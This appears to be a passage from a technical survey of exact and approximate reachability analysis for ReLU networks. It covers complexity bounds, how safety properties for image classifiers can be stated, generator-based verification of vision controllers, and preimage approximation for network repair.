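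To pass an ImageStar through a convolutional layer, the program applies the layer to the centre, applies it without the bias to each generator, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. The amount of computation grows with the number of generators, and the program never has to enumerate the 2^d corners. When the input to a ReLU unit can be either positive or negative, the program makes two copies of the set and adds one inequality on α to each.

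Tran and colleagues illustrate max-pooling with a 4 by 4 grey image in which one pixel has the value 4 + α, where α is between −2 and 2. The other pixels in its block have the values 3, 2 and 0. The largest value is 4 + α when α is at least −1, and 3 when α is below that. The program therefore splits the ImageStar into two, one for each range of α. Because α still refers to the original input, the program can trace a forbidden output back to the inputs that cause it.

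These two ImageStars correspond to two linear regions, and any exact method has to separate them. Star sets therefore avoid the growth in the number of corners but not the growth in the number of regions. Tran and colleagues prove a worst case of 2^N sets for a ReLU layer with N inputs, the same as for vertex-based methods.

Star sets also make each cut slower. They don't list corners, so finding the range of a value requires solving linear programs. For a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values, Tran and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per linear program. Their tool, NNV, first computes rough ranges using only the limits of each α. These are enough for most positions, and NNV solves linear programs for the others. Even so, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took up most of the running time on VGG19, a large classifier of full-size photographs.

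Representing sets by their corners works better when a network has few inputs. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* compares the face lattice with the exact star sets in NNV. On a network with two inputs and 500 ReLU units, both methods computed 16,760 sets, but the face lattice took 25 seconds and NNV took 635. On the first ACAS Xu property, the face lattice finished all 45 networks, while NNV finished 14 within the five-hour limit per network.

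Memory is another limit, because each generator must be as large as the output of the layer it passes through. The first layer of VGG19 outputs 224 × 224 × 64 values, about 3.2 million. Tran and colleagues calculate that an ImageStar with 100 generators of this size takes about 2.4 gigabytes. If every value of a full-size photograph could vary, there would be 150,528 generators, and a single set, stored in full, would take about 3.9 terabytes before the first cut.

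### Regions that an input set really meets

The worst-case bounds cover the whole input space of the least favourable network. A program visits only the regions that the input set touches, and trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. The comparison with NNV included two networks with two inputs and one layer of 500 units, for which the maximum, R(500, 2), is 125,251. The programs found 16,760 sets in one network and 4,339 in the other. These figures overcount the regions, because the experimenters first divided the input box into 1,024 parts to run them in parallel, and a region that crosses a border between parts counts more than once.

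A larger network does not always have more regions. Two of the deeper networks in the same comparison, both with three inputs, model a controller and the machine it steers. The one with 3,057 units in 19 layers produced 462,833 sets, and the one with 3,822 units in 24 layers produced 236,062. The unsafe domain can also be much simpler than the analysis that finds it. In one ACAS Xu network, the inputs that violate the second property fill 104 polytopes.

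Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects performance more than anything else, and that all methods, including theirs, handle large networks only when the input set is small. Their exact results on VGG16 and VGG19 fit this. They drew a straight line between a photograph of a bell pepper and a slightly altered copy that fools the network. Each input set was a segment of that line, at most two ten-millionths of its length, so the inputs varied along only one dimension. The exact analysis of VGG16 took about 64 seconds per segment, hardly longer than an approximate one. On VGG19 it took between 67 and 1,770 seconds.

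On segments starting at least 98% of the way to the altered copy, the exact analysis showed that VGG19 misclassifies some of the images and returned a set of counterexamples, while the approximate analysis returned "unknown". But covering one line would take five million such segments.

### One pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph

Yang and colleagues measured how the number of regions increases as the input set grows. They took one CIFAR-10 image, let the three colour values of one pixel vary within a given radius, and computed the exact reachable domain with face lattices.

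| Radius | Reachable sets | Time (seconds) | Sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42,931 | 49 | 882 |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 766 | 1,002 |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930 | 929 |

The time per set barely changes, so almost all the increase in time comes from the number of sets. Tripling the radius from 0.02 to 0.06 makes the volume of the box 27 times as large and the number of sets 18 times as large. Increasing the radius from 0.06 to 0.10 makes the volume 4.6 times as large and the number of sets 3.6 times as large. The number of sets grows somewhat more slowly than the volume, roughly as the radius to the power 2.5.

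For one pixel this growth is still manageable, because the volume depends on only three inputs. With ten pixels, tripling the radius multiplies the volume by 3^30, about 2 × 10^14. We don't know whether the number of regions would grow as fast, since all of these exact runs vary a single pixel, but the analysis would fail even if it grew much more slowly. A single layer of 50 units can produce 2^50 regions, which would take about 36,000 years to process at 1,000 sets per second.

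Yang and colleagues also compared their program with NNV and several approximate verifiers on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They varied one sensitive pixel in each image, set a time limit of one hour per image and used a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. An image counts as safe if no allowed change causes a misclassification.

| Radius | Face lattice, exact | NNV, exact | Most images that an approximate verifier proved safe |
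|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 safe, 22 unsafe | 77 safe, 22 unsafe, 1 timeout | 77 |
| 0.05 | 35 safe, 65 unsafe | 3 safe, 5 unsafe, the rest unsettled | 10 |
| 0.10 | 13 safe, 83 unsafe, 4 timeouts | No results | 0 |
| 0.15 | 5 safe, 87 unsafe, 8 timeouts | No results | 0 |

NNV ran out of memory at every radius above 0.01. It works through the network layer by layer, so it has to hold all of a layer's sets in memory at once, and each set has its own centre and generators. The face lattice method got further, but the paper's results list four timeouts at radius 0.10 and eight at 0.15, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement in the text that the method settled every image within the time limit.

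The approximate verifiers did not help at the larger radii. At a radius of 0.10, none of them proved any image safe, although the exact analysis shows that at least 13 were. The exact method was therefore worth the computation for one pixel.

### Starting again after every round

An exact analysis can be reused as long as the network stays the same. The first and second ACAS Xu properties share an input box, so the same reachable sets work for both. With face lattices, verifying the first property took 31,312 seconds in total for all 45 networks, and verifying the second then took only 255 seconds.

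Training removes this advantage because it shifts the regions. Changing even one weight in the first layer alters the sums that reach every later layer, so the program has to compute all the polytopes again.

Repeating the analysis multiplies the running time by the number of rounds. This increase is mild compared with exponential growth, but it matters once a single analysis takes most of an hour. The slowest HorizontalCAS repair took 14 rounds. Analysing one pixel of one CIFAR-10 image 14 times at radius 0.10 would take more than 11 hours. If each of the image's 1,024 pixels took as long, analysing them one at a time would take 35 days per round, and the result would still not cover any image in which two pixels change together.

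### Complexity results

The region counts explain why the known exact methods are slow. Complexity theory asks whether any method could be fast on every network. Because the yes/no question is NP-complete, no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for all networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

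Listing all violations is at least as hard as counting them, because adding up the sizes of the listed regions gives the count. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues use this argument in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* to show that listing every safe region of an input box is #P-hard, and they note that the same holds for unsafe regions. As with counting, the result applies to inputs on a grid, which can be as fine as the computer's arithmetic allows.

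They also describe a simple exact procedure, which repeatedly halves the box and calls a complete verifier on each part until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Since the borders of an unsafe domain are usually slanted, the halving would never end without the grid, and each call has to solve an NP-complete problem.

Marzari and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the number of violations even to within a constant factor. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when there are no violations, so the algorithm would also answer the yes/no question of whether any exist.

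None of this rules out a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs. For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed number of layers, a program can visit all the regions in polynomial time, since n^((ℓ−1)d) is then a fixed power of n. But that power rises with d. An algorithm whose running time was some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size would be much better. Problems that have such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). Deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is one such problem.

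Froese and colleagues proved that verification is very unlikely to belong to this class. They translated a graph problem into the question of whether any input makes a network's output positive. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The resulting network has one hidden layer, and its number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. In earlier hardness proofs the number of inputs could grow without restriction, so those proofs left open whether verification is easier when d is small.

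The translation makes the verification problem W[1]-hard, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT equals W[1]. Most researchers assume that these classes differ, as they do for P and NP. For deeper networks, the problem is hard for higher classes in the same hierarchy. With enough layers, it is NP-hard even for a single input, which is consistent with depth multiplying the number of regions.

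These are all worst-case results, so they do not prove that any particular trained classifier is hard to verify. Verifiers settle many large instances that, according to the theory, could have been intractable.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues had also proved the sharper result that the running time must grow at least like n raised to a power proportional to d, or to ℓ when d is fixed, so visiting every region is essentially the best possible strategy. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted this conjecture in October 2026, a few weeks after the latest version of their paper.

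The refutation affects only the results that assume ETH:

| Result for ReLU networks | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm decides every case | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm counts or lists all violations | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm estimates the count to within a constant factor | P ≠ NP | Stands |
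| The power of n must rise with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| That power must rise in proportion to the number of inputs, or of layers | ETH | Has lost its support |

The assumption that FPT and W[1] differ is somewhat less secure than before, because it followed from ETH and now has to be assumed separately. But the refutation does not show that the two classes are equal.

It is again an open question whether the exponent of n, the number of units, must rise in proportion to d, the number of inputs, or can rise more slowly. Pilipczuk (2017) observed in *ETH and SETH lower bounds* that the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] seems too weak to distinguish a running time of n^√k from one of n^k, where k is the parameter. A verification algorithm whose exponent grows only with the square root of d is therefore conceivable. It would be a major advance for networks with a few dozen inputs,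 but it would still be too slow for whole images, where 50 units and 3,072 inputs make n^√d about 10^94.

The 3-SAT algorithm behind the refutation offers no practical shortcut either. According to Aaronson (2026), its running time for n variables grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), only slightly slower than exponential growth. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory can hold.

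## What safety properties can be stated for an image classifier?

For an image classifier, the set U of forbidden outputs in a safety property is easy to write down. If the network must never miss a pedestrian, U contains every output in which some other label scores at least as high as "pedestrian". The input set I is harder to specify, because it would have to contain every image of a pedestrian and no other images.

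ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because each of its inputs is a physical quantity. Its third property concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the seven inequalities that define this situation. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, and the intruder's heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, almost a half-turn. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. For every input that satisfies all seven, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

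Safety properties that refer to objects such as pedestrians are hard to state because nobody has defined those objects in terms of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head, but a leg has no definition in pixels either. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs. A formula for a stop sign would have to capture every position, shape, angle and colour, and anyone who had it could program a detector without machine learning. Even the set of meaningful images has no description. As *CAMUS* (2019) points out, any grid of numbers from 0 to 255 is technically an image, but few such grids show anything.

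Researchers therefore state properties that do without a definition, or that take one from a labelled photograph, a second network or a simulator.

### Small changes to a labelled photograph

Local robustness starts from a photograph x₀ to which a person has given the label c. The usual version lets every pixel value change by at most ε:

I = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

U contains the outputs where another label scores at least as high as c. The set I is a box with one dimension for each value in the image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the most common way to approximate the images a network will receive is to take a small region of this kind around every training image.

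A common objection is that robustness to pixel changes is not safety. The boxes leave out every scene that differs much from the chosen photographs, and ordinary changes to a scene often change pixel values a lot. If a white digit on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, some values change from 0 to 1, so only a box that spans the full range of values contains the moved digit. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) object that pixel noise misses variations such as lighting and skid marks on a runway. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) add that many real effects have only a few dimensions, which pixel distances don't capture.

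The objection is correct, since a network can be robust around every test photograph and still miss the next pedestrian. But a violation of local robustness is a real fault. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a change too small to see that makes a car's network overlook a pedestrian, which is dangerous. They also argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs outside any data set. The proof also needs no model of the camera or the street. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the popularity of local robustness to the fact that it can be stated without characterising a set of images. Local robustness is best seen as a necessary condition for safety, provided that ε is small enough for the label to stay correct.

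A property can also let only a chosen set S of pixel values change, by up to r:

I = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ r for i in S, and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ otherwise }

The dimension is then three for each colour pixel, and r can be large. Yang and colleagues tested this property in their one-pixel experiments, where it could represent a speck of dirt on the lens. It does not cover changes elsewhere in the image. If the property allows changes to *any* k pixels, I becomes a union of boxes, one for each choice of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the union has 1,024 boxes for one pixel, 523,776 for two and about 178 million for three.

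### Brightness, rotation and other transformations

A transformation T with a parameter t turns one photograph into a family of images:

I = { T(x₀, t) : a ≤ t ≤ b }

For brightness, T adds t to every pixel value. The images lie on a straight line, so I has one dimension however large the photograph is. A verifier can treat T as an extra first layer and analyse a network whose only input is t. ReLU units can keep pixel values within the required range of 0 to 1, because max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) equals z clipped to that range. Contrast, which multiplies every value by the same factor, adds a second parameter. The exact method for aircraft networks therefore applies to these properties in principle, although a large classifier can divide even a line into very many linear regions.

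Rotation also has a single parameter, the angle, but pixel values are not a linear function of it. The images lie on a curve, which a polytope-based verifier has to enclose in a larger set. Estornell and colleagues construct a map from states to images that a verifier can bound in this way, and prove that the resulting reachable sets contain the true ones.

These properties can cover changes far too large for a pixel box. But they cover only listed transformations of one photograph, so a proof for all rotations of one pedestrian photograph doesn't extend to a photograph of a pedestrian in a different coat.

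### Global robustness

Global robustness removes the dependence on chosen photographs. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *REGLO*, define it for a region X of inputs and a set Ω of allowed changes:

‖f(x) − f(x + Δ)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every Δ in Ω

A verifier usually checks this by analysing two copies of the network side by side, one on the original input and one on the changed input. For CIFAR-10, the image and the change together have 6,144 dimensions. If X contains every possible image, the property also covers photographs that nobody has taken yet.

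However, this definition requires only consistency, so a network that gives the same scores to every image satisfies it. It also has to limit the change in scores rather than require a fixed label, because any useful classifier gives different labels to some nearly identical images, such as two on either side of the border between cat and dog. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer variant, confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change close to the border between two classes. Xie and colleagues point out that counterexamples to global properties often have little value because they are unlike any image the network will be given.

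### Properties stated through a second network

Xie and colleagues propose letting a second network supply the missing definition. If g is a network that recognises stop signs and f controls a car, the property is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The input set is the whole pixel space, which includes meaningless images. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, is used to exclude them. It reproduces unfamiliar images poorly, so the property has to hold only where the reproduction error is small.

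This leaves out every stop sign that g misses, and it counts f as wrong where g falsely detects one. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks do not make the same errors. A detector for a single concept can also branch off from a late layer of the network, which *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* describes as a common arrangement. Such a detector cannot recover information that the earlier layers have lost.

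Xie and colleagues tested the approach on very small networks. For traffic signs, they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and gave each recogniser g 15 hidden units. Their verifier proved, for every traffic-sign network they tried, that the classifier f gave the right label whenever g recognised a sign. They suspect that the low resolution made this possible. On handwritten digits, every run that finished found a counterexample. A recogniser with 15 hidden units is a poor definition of a traffic sign, and a better recogniser would make verification harder because the verifier has to analyse both f and g.

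### Replacing the camera with a generator

A simulator can define which images show a pedestrian by starting from the scene instead of the image. Someone places a pedestrian in the simulated street, so every image rendered from that scene shows one. *CAMUS* proposed including the simulator in the property but left the formal description of its procedures for later work. *Generate and Verify* (2020) likewise analyses a region of meaningful scene settings instead of a region of pixels.

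Later studies made this practical by training a generative network G to imitate the camera. G takes the state s, such as a position and an angle, and a few latent variables z, which stand for everything else that can vary in the image. Joining G to the network f gives one network, f(G(s, z)), with only a few inputs. "Never miss a pedestrian" then has a formula:

f(G(s, z)) = "pedestrian" for every s in S and every z in Z

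The main studies apply the idea to controllers whose networks estimate a position or distance from each image instead of choosing a label. The verifier tracks the vehicle over many steps.

Katz, Corso and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 inputs. Using 10,000 images from a flight simulator, they trained a generator that produces an image from the two state variables and two latent variables, which reduced the number of inputs from 128 to four. They then divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles the controller could output for any image the generator could produce, and these bounds determined which cells the aircraft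 could reach next.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the initial heading error is reasonably small. From a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The generator often produced faulty images at the extremes of the latent variables, so the researchers narrowed the range of these variables from ±1 to ±0.8. By their own measure, this hardly reduced the generator's coverage of the training images, but it changed the set of images to which the proof applies.

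Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced the over-approximation in this method. Rounding the reachable states up to whole cells after every step adds states that the aircraft can't reach, and the excess accumulates. They joined several steps into one longer network so that they could round less often. Joining two steps at a time shrank the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240.

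They also introduced a harder test, in which a car has to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells, and the generator produces images of 32 by 32 pixels. With the controller acting 20 times a second, the one-step method proved no cell safe and the three-step method proved 2,669. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all the remaining cells, proving 3,867 of them safe. Forward analysis, which bounds the states the car can reach at each step, accounted for 2,208 of these. Working backwards from the crash to the states that could lead to it added 1,105, and tighter approximations and finer splitting added almost all the rest. They also attempted a colour version, whose images have 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph.

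| Images and verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed almost all of the unsettled colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. The lower dimension therefore makes verification possible, but it still takes a lot of compute because the verifier has to bound every unit in both networks. The type of network also affects how much can be proved. In the colour test, they used a convolutional network to read the distance. With the original benchmark's larger, attention-based network, they proved only 10 cells safe in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120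 for the convolutional one.

### Does the generator match the camera?

All these proofs cover only the images that G can produce. They carry over to the real vehicle if, for every state, the camera's images lie within G(s, Z), but nobody has proved this for any of the generators. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that the validity of such generators "remains in question".

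This limitation is normal in verification. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that model checking, an established method for hardware and software, often proves facts about a simplified model rather than the original system. Cai and colleagues also rightly argue that the approach offers more than simulations and tests, which check only individual runs. However, a generator's omissions are hard to find, whereas an engineer can read the assumptions in a hand-written model.

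Other defenders measure how closely the generator's images match the training images. For each training image, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce. For their chosen generator, the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The same test showed that a generator they rejected left out large parts of the centre line. This is useful evidence against gross omissions, but all the images came from 200 metres of one simulated runway.

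Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator's abstract latent variables with physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. They also compared generated images with unseen simulator images by structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Their colour generator scored 0.823 and the earlier one 0.489. The grey generator for which they settled all 10,000 cells was also an earlier one and scored only 0.449, so the most complete proof concerns images that reproduce the street poorly.

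In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that an image generator only has to match the camera in what the controller responds to. They trained theirs to produce images that lead to the same control actions as real camera frames. Averaged over 20 starting states, the simulated paths differed from the true ones by 0.07% to 0.8% of the range of states on three simple control tasks, and by 4.45% on a braking task. These averages are not upper limits on the error. The generator also has no latent variables, so it produces one image per state and leaves out variation in weather or lighting.

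Geng, Waite and colleagues bound the perception error statistically instead of generating images. They collect errors from sample runs and choose a limit that a new error will stay within with a set probability. With 99 independent errors, for example, a new error has a 95% chance of staying within the 95th smallest. This assumes the new case comes from the same source as the samples. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) found that limits set on synthetic images of spacecraft did not hold for real ones. Translating the synthetic images into a realistic style restored most of the lost reliability, but measuring the remaining shortfall requires labelled real images.

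### Consequences for repair

The choice of property decides how many input sets a repair has to make safe, and whether the resulting proof covers new photographs.

| Property | Dimensions of the input set | Input sets to repair | Does the proof cover new photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 3,072 for CIFAR-10 | One per chosen photograph | No |
| Changes to k colour pixels | 3k | One per photograph and choice of pixels | No |
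| Brightness or rotation | 1 | One per photograph | No |
| Global robustness | 6,144 for CIFAR-10 | One | Yes, but only for consistency |
| Second network | 3,072 for CIFAR-10 | One | Yes, where the second network is right |
| Generator | 4 for taxiing, 6 for braking with grey images | One | Yes, if the generator can produce them |

Repairing local robustness on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs means removing the violations from 50,000 boxes, each of which can contain many unsafe linear regions. The same weights determine the network's output on every box, so a correction in one can cause a violation in another. The repaired network may well be more robust on new photographs, but each one needs a separate proof.

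Global robustness has a single input set, but its violations can be spread over many linear regions. If a small change in the input moves the output by more than ε, the network must be steep somewhere between the two inputs, and a ReLU network has a constant slope within each region. Fu and colleagues therefore search for regions that are too steep and correct them by changing only the last layer's weights, which leaves the borders of the regions in place. The correction can make other regions steeper, so the method has to alternate between searching and correcting.

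With a second network, a repair inherits that network's mistakes. Wherever g wrongly sees a stop sign, the repair would teach f to brake.

A generator is the closest match to the aircraft setting. Training would change the weights of f but not G, and the unsafe domain would lie in a space with only a few dimensions. Cai and colleagues could use exact reachability analysis on the combined taxiing network, but not on the larger braking networks. These studies verify their controllers but do not repair them.

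A repair would also need a property that some controller can satisfy. The car in the braking test can decelerate at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. The obstacle is closer than that in about 31% of the state space. Most of the 3,464 cells with a crash therefore contain states from which no controller could stop in time. Repair should leave those states out of I.

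Geng, Li and colleagues fit their generator to the responses of one particular controller. Repair changes those responses, so the match between the generator and the camera would have to be measured again for the repaired controller.

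## Can the unsafe domain be approximated?

Repair uses the unsafe domain for two purposes. During training, the domain supplies the inputs to correct. After training, an empty domain proves that the network is safe. An approximation can usually serve only one of these purposes.

An empty over-approximation of the unsafe domain proves the network is safe. A non-empty one may include harmless inputs, and training that treats these as faults can spoil correct behaviour. To avoid this, a program can draw inputs from the set, run the network on each and keep only the violations. This works well only if violations make up a reasonable share of the set.

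Every point in an under-approximation is a valid training example. But if the under-approximation is empty, the program may have missed the violations that remain. A statistical estimate allows some error in both directions and limits that error with a stated probability.

If a program has found inputs that are certainly safe, the remaining inputs over-approximate the unsafe domain.

### Following only the most sensitive units

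Yang and colleagues speed up their exact analysis of image classifiers by dropping most of the sets. In each layer, their program ranks the units by how strongly a small change in a unit's input affects the network's output, and selects a preset share from the top. When a selected unit cuts a set in two, the program keeps both pieces. At any other unit, it keeps only the piece with more vertices, which Yang and colleagues expect to carry more of the set's geometry. That piece may not be the larger one or the one that contains the violations.

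The remaining sets are exact, so the program can still trace a forbidden output back to the inputs that cause it. These runs vary one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image within a radius of 0.10:

| Share of units selected | Reachable sets | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 143 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 11,445 | 24.2 |
| 60% | 223,970 | 268.3 |
| 80% | 835,045 | 968.7 |
| 100% (exact) | 2,722,864 | 2,930.1 |

With 1% of the units, the program keeps about one set in 19,000. On plots of the two highest class scores, these few sets still trace the outline of the reachable domain fairly well, which helps in a search for the worst output. They are much worse for estimating how much of the input set is unsafe. Even with 80% of the units, more than two thirds of the sets are missing.

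Yang and colleagues also used the method to attack networks. Their program analyses one pixel, changes it to the value that brings the image closest to a misclassification, and moves on to the next pixel. Each pixel took about 2 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network and 25 seconds on VGG16. Many pixels may end up altered, but each analysis varies only three inputs, so the search can miss changes that cause a misclassification only in combination.

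### Enclosing every violation

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) over-approximates the unsafe domain with a method called INVPROP, which encloses the domain between hyperplanes. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP finds a number b such that c·x ≥ b for every unsafe input x. The best b is the minimum of c·x over the unsafe domain, but this is as hard to compute as the domain itself, so INVPROP computes a lower bound on that minimum instead.

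Suppose that an input is unsafe when g(x) ≤ 0. For any number γ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier,

minimum of c·x over the unsafe inputs ≥ minimum of c·x + γ·g(x) over all inputs in I

This holds because the added term is never positive on an unsafe input. For example, the two-input network from the explanation of exact repair has output y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and outputs above 1 are forbidden, so g(x) = 1 − y. With γ = 1 and c·x = x₁, the right-hand side is the minimum of x₁ + 1 − y over the square, which is 0. Every unsafe input therefore has x₁ ≥ 0, so this one cut removes the left half of the square.

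In a larger network, even the minimum on the right is hard to compute. INVPROP replaces each ReLU with linear bounds and adjusts γ and the slopes of those bounds by gradient ascent. Every setting gives a valid cut, so the program can stop at any time. INVPROP also uses the output condition to tighten the bounds inside the network, because it only has to consider inputs that lead to forbidden outputs. On one control task, repeated tightening reduced the volume of the enclosing set by four orders of magnitude.

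A set bounded by flat cuts is convex, but an unsafe domain usually is not. In the two-input network, the smallest convex set that contains all the violations is the right half of the square, which has an area of 2, while the violations cover only 1.25. The mismatch is worse for the network that adds up absolute values, because its unsafe domain has a piece in every corner of the box. The only convex set inside the box that contains all these pieces is the box itself.

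Dividing the input set and enclosing the violations in each part separately gives a tighter approximation. For a small outlier detector with two inputs, dividing the set into four parts reduced the enclosed area from 4.39 to 1.14 times the true area. Kotha and colleagues warn that this strategy might not scale to more dimensions.

"Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages" uses INVPROP to enclose preimages for networks with at most six inputs. The six-input network steers a drone. The paper also applies INVPROP to an object detector with 8,112 inputs, but only to answer the yes/no question faster. Of 116 difficult cases, an existing verifier proved 48 within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP raised the number to 54.

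### Collecting inputs that are certainly unsafe

Linear bounds can also produce an under-approximation. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced an algorithm for this. It computes a linear function that never exceeds the network's output. Wherever this function is above the threshold, the output must be too, so those inputs form the under-approximation. *PREMAP* extended the algorithm to over-approximations.

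Since max(0, z) is at least z, y in the two-input network is at least (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Every input with x₁ > 0.5 is therefore unsafe. This strip has an area of 1, or 80% of the unsafe domain, and the program found it without cutting anything.

To find more, the program splits the problem on a ReLU unit. In one part the unit is on, in the other it is off, and in both its output is exactly linear. Splitting on the first unit, h₁, improves both approximations, and splitting on both units makes them exact:

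| Units split | Area certainly unsafe | True unsafe area | Area possibly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| h₁ | 1.125 | 1.25 | 2.67 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A large network has too many units to split them all. The program uses random samples to estimate which part has the largest gap between the approximation and the true set, and splits that part next. It can stop at any time with a valid result. The polytopes are guaranteed to lie inside the preimage whatever the samples are, but the reported coverage depends on them.

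Björklund and colleagues made the algorithm fast enough for small convolutional networks. Their version, PREMAP2, splits units whose linear bounds are especially loose and draws new samples when a part has too few. They tested it on images of 32 by 32 pixels in which a rectangular patch could take any colours. The patches ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, so between 27 and 108 inputs varied. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original PREMAP and 13% for ProbSpec, which splits the ranges of the inputs instead of the units.

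These figures are for the safe inputs, the ones that keep their label. If 1% of the possible patches cause a misclassification, an under-approximation that covers 90% of the safe patches accounts for 89.1% of the input set and leaves 10.9% undecided. This remainder contains every violation, but more than nine tenths of it is safe. It therefore narrows the search for training examples but does not closely describe the unsafe domain.

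The over-approximations are even less informative about violations. Björklund and colleagues stop when the approximation is at most 1.1 times the size of the true set. If more than 91% of the patches are safe, the whole input set meets this condition, so the program stops at once without ruling out any safe label. A repairer would do better to apply PREMAP2 directly to the forbidden outputs. The algorithm requires a single convex output set, so this takes a separate run for each wrong label.

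In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) avoid the approximation by using a different type of predictor. Its output is the minimum of several functions, each of which increases with distance from a learned centre. The inputs with an output below a given level therefore form a union of ellipsoids, which a program can compute exactly. They prove that such a predictor can approximate any continuous function, but the theorem gives no upper bound on the number of ellipsoids needed. An engineer would also have to replace the existing classifier rather than repair it.

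### Sampling with a stated confidence

Sampling needs no linear bounds, because the program only runs the network. Suppose it draws n points at random from a box and all of them are unsafe. If the unsafe share of the box were less than R, the probability of this result would be less than Rⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the program needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this is 6.908 / 0.00501, or 1,379 samples after rounding up. If all 1,379 are unsafe, at least 99.5% of the box is unsafe, with 99.9% confidence. The sample count does not depend on the number of inputs or the network's size. The same calculation works for boxes in which every sample is safe.

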